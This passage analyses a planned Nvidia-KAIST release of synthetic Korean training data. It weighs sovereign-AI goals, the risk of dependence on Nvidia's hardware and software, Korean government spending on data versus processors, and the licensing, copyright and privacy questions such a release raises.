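A dataset suits this aim because one company can use it without leaving less for others. Each large developer now translates, annotates and generates Korean samples for itself, as SK Telecom did with its 2.7 million post-training samples. A good public dataset could spare large companies some of that work and give start-ups without annotators data they could not afford to make.

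Foreign companies could download an open dataset too. According to EconoTimes, Kim said that building South Korea's research capacity took priority over barring overseas competitors. Barring them would probably achieve little anyway, because companies like Google and DeepSeek, unlike Korean graduate students, can pay for their own Korean text. Still, the release could hurt some Korean companies. If it helped a Chinese model learn to address a grandmother properly, Koreans who use that model would benefit, but LG and Naver would lose an advantage over its developer.

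The argument about research capacity applies more to the lab's methods than to its data. Many of the documents will go out of date, but a Korean team that has learned to generate and filter them can make new ones without Nvidia's help. Nvidia will also gain some of that skill through its internships and hiring in Korea.

### The case that free data deepen dependence

Sovereign AI is the policy aim of building AI on a country's own language, data and infrastructure. After Nvidia released its Korean personas in April, the Korean technology news site Digital Today (2026) argued that Nvidia's strategy conflicts with this aim, because a foreign company makes the Korean data and they are used most efficiently on that company's hardware.

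The article compares the strategy with CUDA, Nvidia's free platform for programming its processors. CUDA costs nothing, but a program written for it needs Nvidia hardware, so developers who have built on it find it expensive to switch. Digital Today describes Nvidia's Korean offer as a package with four layers:

1. Nemotron models, which developers can download and adapt.
2. Datasets, including the personas.
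3. NeMo, a set of software tools for training models.
4. Nvidia's processors, the only layer that isn't free.

Nvidia designed some of these layers to fit one another. In its Blackwell generation of processors, a link called NVLink 72 lets 72 processors use each other's memory, and Nvidia designed the structure of its Nemotron 3 models for processors linked this way. It also pretrains with four-bit numbers, a very compact format, in a way that matches Blackwell's circuits. Digital Today expects Korean companies to face more pressure to adopt Nvidia's software and hardware as they use more of its data.

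Korean companies do use several layers of Nvidia's technology at once. 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 젠슨 황 만난 LG·SKT·업스테이지…독자 AI 2차전 변수될까*, reported in June that LG AI Research planned to improve its EXAONE models with Blackwell processors, NeMo, Nvidia's software for running models faster, and Nemotron datasets. This doesn't show that the data led LG to the processors, because a company that already trains on Nvidia hardware has good reason to try Nvidia's free data.

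### Which parts of a dataset can tie a user to Nvidia?

The comparison with CUDA is weak for text. A programmer has to rewrite CUDA code before it will run on another company's processors, but a file containing a Korean letter can be used on any machine without changes. The way the lab publishes other parts of a release could create some dependence on Nvidia.

| Part of the release | Could it tie users to Nvidia? | How the lab could avoid this |
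|---|---|---|
| Plain text | No | Nothing needed |
| Text already converted to token numbers | To one tokenizer | Publish the text as well |
| Markers for speakers and tool calls | Slightly, though a short program can convert them | Document the format |
| The generating model's probabilities for each token | To that model's tokenizer | Make them an optional extra |
| Practice tasks with a program that scores answers | Yes, if the program needs Nvidia's software | Write the scoring program in ordinary code |
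| Instructions for generating more data | Partly, if they work only in Nvidia's software | Publish the prompts, steps and seed data |
| Corrections and updates | Yes, if only the lab can make them | Publish the methods and let others take over |

The scoring programs matter most for reinforcement learning. A developer who gets 10,000 tool-use tasks but can't run the scoring program outside NeMo has to adopt NeMo or rebuild the program. If the same tasks came as plain text, each with a known answer, the developer could choose whether to use NeMo.

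If most Korean developers trained on the same million documents, their models might also pick up the same stiff phrases or mistaken facts, and switching to another processor would not fix the problem. Other sources of data would limit it. The lab's million documents would contain about 1.2 billion tokens, as estimated earlier, which is less than 0.1% of the 1.56 trillion tokens that the science ministry released in August. The state-backed institute KETI has published Korean datasets too.

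The Korean start-up Motif Technologies is a useful test of the dependence argument. It took about 70% of the pretraining tokens for its Motif 3 model from Nvidia's open data but designed the model itself. Motif says that in August the model ranked tenth in the world and fourth among models with downloadable weights (이, 2026, *모티프, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…글로벌 AI '톱5' 도전*). Motif therefore used Nvidia's data without having to copy Nemotron or give up competing. But it announced in November that Nvidia would join its next round of investment. As a shareholder, Nvidia could influence Motif in ways that it cannot by supplying free data, though nobody has shown that the data led to the investment.

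Korea's larger ties with Nvidia also have little to do with Korean text. SK Telecom plans to build a gigawatt-scale AI data centre by 2027 using Nvidia's DSX platform, according to Park (2026), in *Dream factory*. The government had also chosen Nvidia as its supplier before anyone promised a million samples. On 19 July, four days before Nvidia and KAIST announced the lab, 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*, reported that the science ministry intended to spend its whole 2027 processor budget on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation.

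### Two meanings of sovereign AI

Much of the dispute is over what has to be Korean. The government's own purchase of Nvidia processors already fails to meet Digital Today's definition, which includes infrastructure. The national foundation model contest uses a narrower test. In this contest, the government gives rival Korean teams computing time, data and other support, and eliminates the weakest in stages.

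*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the government disqualified Naver after the first round because its entry included parts of Alibaba's Qwen models that handle images and sound. Naver said it could replace them with its own at any time. The government decided that teams could borrow a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. It let Motif enter a model trained largely on Nvidia's data. Motif was eliminated in August, but its published complaint was about how the judges scored benchmarks. A Korean team that trains its own model on the joint lab's data should therefore still qualify as independent by the contest's standard.

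That standard makes sense if the main danger is losing access to a model. Kan and colleagues point out that the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 this year, and they expect access to the strongest American models to become more restricted. A Korean company that trains its own model on downloaded data can keep using the model and the data even if the supplier stops publishing. But it would still need processors, and the US government can restrict exports of those too. Nvidia's data could therefore make Korea less dependent on American models without reducing its dependence on American hardware.

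### Why Nvidia gives data away

Bryan Catanzaro, the Nvidia vice-president who presented the personas in Seoul, explained the company's interest during an April lecture at Seoul National University. Digital Today quotes him as saying, "Whenever good things happen in AI, it is an opportunity for Nvidia to grow."

If free data persuade ten Korean companies to train models and eight of them choose Nvidia processors, Nvidia gains even though all ten could have chosen another supplier. National models especially help sales, because ten countries that each train their own model need more processors for training than ten that rent the same American model. Kan and colleagues call Nvidia the largest supporter of sovereign AI, a term Nvidia also uses in its marketing. In a customer story, NVIDIA (2026) presents its data-cleaning software, NeMo Curator, as a way for the Korean company Trillion Labs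 to advance sovereign AI.

Catanzaro said another reason Nvidia develops models is that it could not have made Blackwell without a deep understanding of how neural networks are built. He said datasets similar to the Korean personas had proved very useful in products in other languages. He also argued that developers have more options when they can start from open technology and customise it.

Nvidia and its critics therefore agree that the free releases help to sell hardware, but disagree about how easily users could leave Nvidia. Those who use only the personas could leave easily, because the personas are text with a licence that allows commercial use on any machine. Leaving would take much more work for a company that has built its whole training process on NeMo.

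### Has Korea neglected data?

State spending up to 2026 supports Kim's complaint that Korea has paid less attention to data than to models and computing. In the first round of the contest, the government spent about $45 million (roughly 61 billion won) on data, according to Kan and colleagues. The 2026 budget for 10,000 advanced processors was about 2 trillion won, some 33 times as much, according to 최 (2026) in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The comparison is rough because the processors also serve users outside the contest.

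Most of the $45 million went to Korean companies for material such as books, news articles and broadcasts, which all the competing teams could use. Each team also got about $2 million to obtain its own data. The science ministry's August release seems to come from this smaller share, because 김 (2026), in *'독파모' 학습데이터 29종 푼다…1.56조 토큰 'AI허브' 개방*, reports that the five teams assembled the released data with 15 billion won, or 3 billion won (about $2.2 million) each. So the government has probably paid for a lot of Korean text that the public still can't use.

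The teams had to publish at least half of the data they obtained with that 15 billion won. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI published everything that passed the official checks, while LG published a selection large enough to meet its quota. The ministry plans to release data from the second round as well. Korea can therefore also get shared data by making sharing a condition of public funding.

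The government plans to spend far more on both processors and data in 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a project to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. The government has set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) for it, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. Data would get 17% of the total, but its share of wider budgets is very different.

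| Budget for 2027 | Total, trillion won | Frontier project's data as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| State money for the frontier project | 4.7 | 17% |
| Science ministry, leading AI models and technology | 5.6 | 14% |
| Science ministry, all AI | 9.4 | 8% |
| Government spending on AI, chips and data centres | 21.3 | 4% |

The ministry's totals come from 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, a report on the September budget proposal. According to Stan (2026), in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*, President Lee gave the last total in November. The lower shares understate spending on data because the wider budgets include other data projects, such as one for robots.

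Even 17% is hard to call neglect, since 800 billion won is about 13 times what the government spent on data in the contest's first round. A larger share may not be better either. SK Telecom had roughly twice as many tokens as it had the computing time to train on, so more raw text would not have helped it much. Kim's complaint is really about good Korean data, and the ministry seems to agree with him. It wants about a trillion tokens of high-quality data for its 800 billion won, or about 800,000 won per million tokens, while the August release cost about 9,600 won per million. Part of the difference must reflect the kind of data, since web text is cheaper than specialist records, but the ministry is clearly prepared to pay for quality.

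At the higher price, a million 500-word documents from the joint lab would be worth about 960 million won ($710,000) and would supply 0.12% of the tokens the ministry wants. Whether the documents are open matters much more to Korean developers than how many there are, because the ministry's trillion tokens may go only to the companies in the frontier project. Neither Nam nor 서 mentions a duty to publish them.

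Who will run the project is also uncertain. The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. In October the science minister told a parliamentary audit that this could look like favouritism, because each contest team gets about 1,000 processors and the new project will provide more than 10,000. The ministry therefore decided to invite applications separately and to buy a stake rather than give a grant, as 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reports. An opposition lawmaker objected that a company with 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors could still gain a monopoly. If none of the private money were spent on data, data would account for only 5% of the 16 trillion won total.

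The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, but the final amount for the frontier project is not yet clear. 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*, reports that lawmakers cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, but does not list the AI items. The final research budget includes 4.0 trillion won for AI, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. That is less than the 4.7 trillion planned for the frontier project alone, so if the project kept its full funding, at least some of it must be elsewhere in the budget.

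### Who could use the release

The licence will decide much of who gains. The joint lab could follow any of three existing models.

| Terms | Korean start-up | Foreign company | University researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0, as for the original personas | Can train a product if it credits the source | Same | Can use and share the data with credit |
| Non-commercial, as for *Privasis* | Research only | Research only | Can use the data for research |
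| AI Hub, as for the ministry's August release | Free download | Outside the offer | Free download for Korean nationals |

CC BY 4.0 fits Kim's stated aims best. Its permissions don't depend on the user's nationality or hardware, and Nvidia can't revoke them for anyone who keeps to the license's terms, even if it stops publishing new personas.

A generous licence only helps if the lab has the right to grant it. If the terms of the model that generates the data restrict the use of its output, publishing the samples might break the lab's contract, and cautious companies would avoid the data even if they had never signed that contract. Nvidia's open licence for earlier Nemotron models permits commercial use, and Nvidia claims no ownership of their output. A Nemotron model would therefore be a safe choice if the version the lab uses has the same terms. Nvidia used Google's Gemma to write the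 personas, so it doesn't insist on its own models.

#### Copyright

Copyright affects both the material the lab starts from and the text it produces. Korea's Copyright Act doesn't protect laws, official notices or court judgments, so the lab can safely use them as seed data. To use blog posts, news articles or books without the owner's permission, the lab would have to rely on fair use. Korean courts judge fair use by the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market, and the result is hard to predict. Publishing a dataset is also riskier than training on the same text privately, because anyone can search a published dataset for copied passages. The lab should compare its samples with their sources before release.

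The Act defines a work as a creative expression of human thoughts or feelings, so text that a model writes by itself probably has no copyright in Korea. That could weaken a restrictive licence. But the Act also gives people who invest substantially in making a database a separate five-year right over it. Anyone could probably quote a single letter to Park Yeong-suk, but someone who copied the whole collection against the lab's terms might infringe this right.

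#### Personal information

Korea's Personal Information Protection Act covers information about living people who can be identified from it, either alone or when easily combined with other information. A major advantage of synthetic documents is that the law does not cover invented people, such as a fictional patient. But the model that generates the documents can reproduce some details of real people from its own training data, which the law still covers.

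To include real hospital letters, the lab could replace names and other identifying details with codes. The law allows researchers to use such data without consent for scientific purposes, including commercial research. But an open download is a poor way to share the letters, because the lab couldn't control who tried to identify the patients. A possible solution comes from AI Hub, where 김 reports that users must apply to work with some of the data inside a secure online space. Two public bodies also checked the August release for personal information and harmful content, and left out data with licence restrictions.

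#### Ownership of the lab's work

The lab has not settled its intellectual property terms, which will affect its methods as well as its data. Under Korean patent law, a co-owner needs the other owners' consent to license a patent. If Nvidia and KAIST jointly patented a way of filtering Korean text, either could stop the other from licensing it to Naver. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to publish the method, code and data under open licences. An industry partner that supplied manuals or customer enquiries might want its own conditions, so the lab would need to agree on those before mixing in that material.
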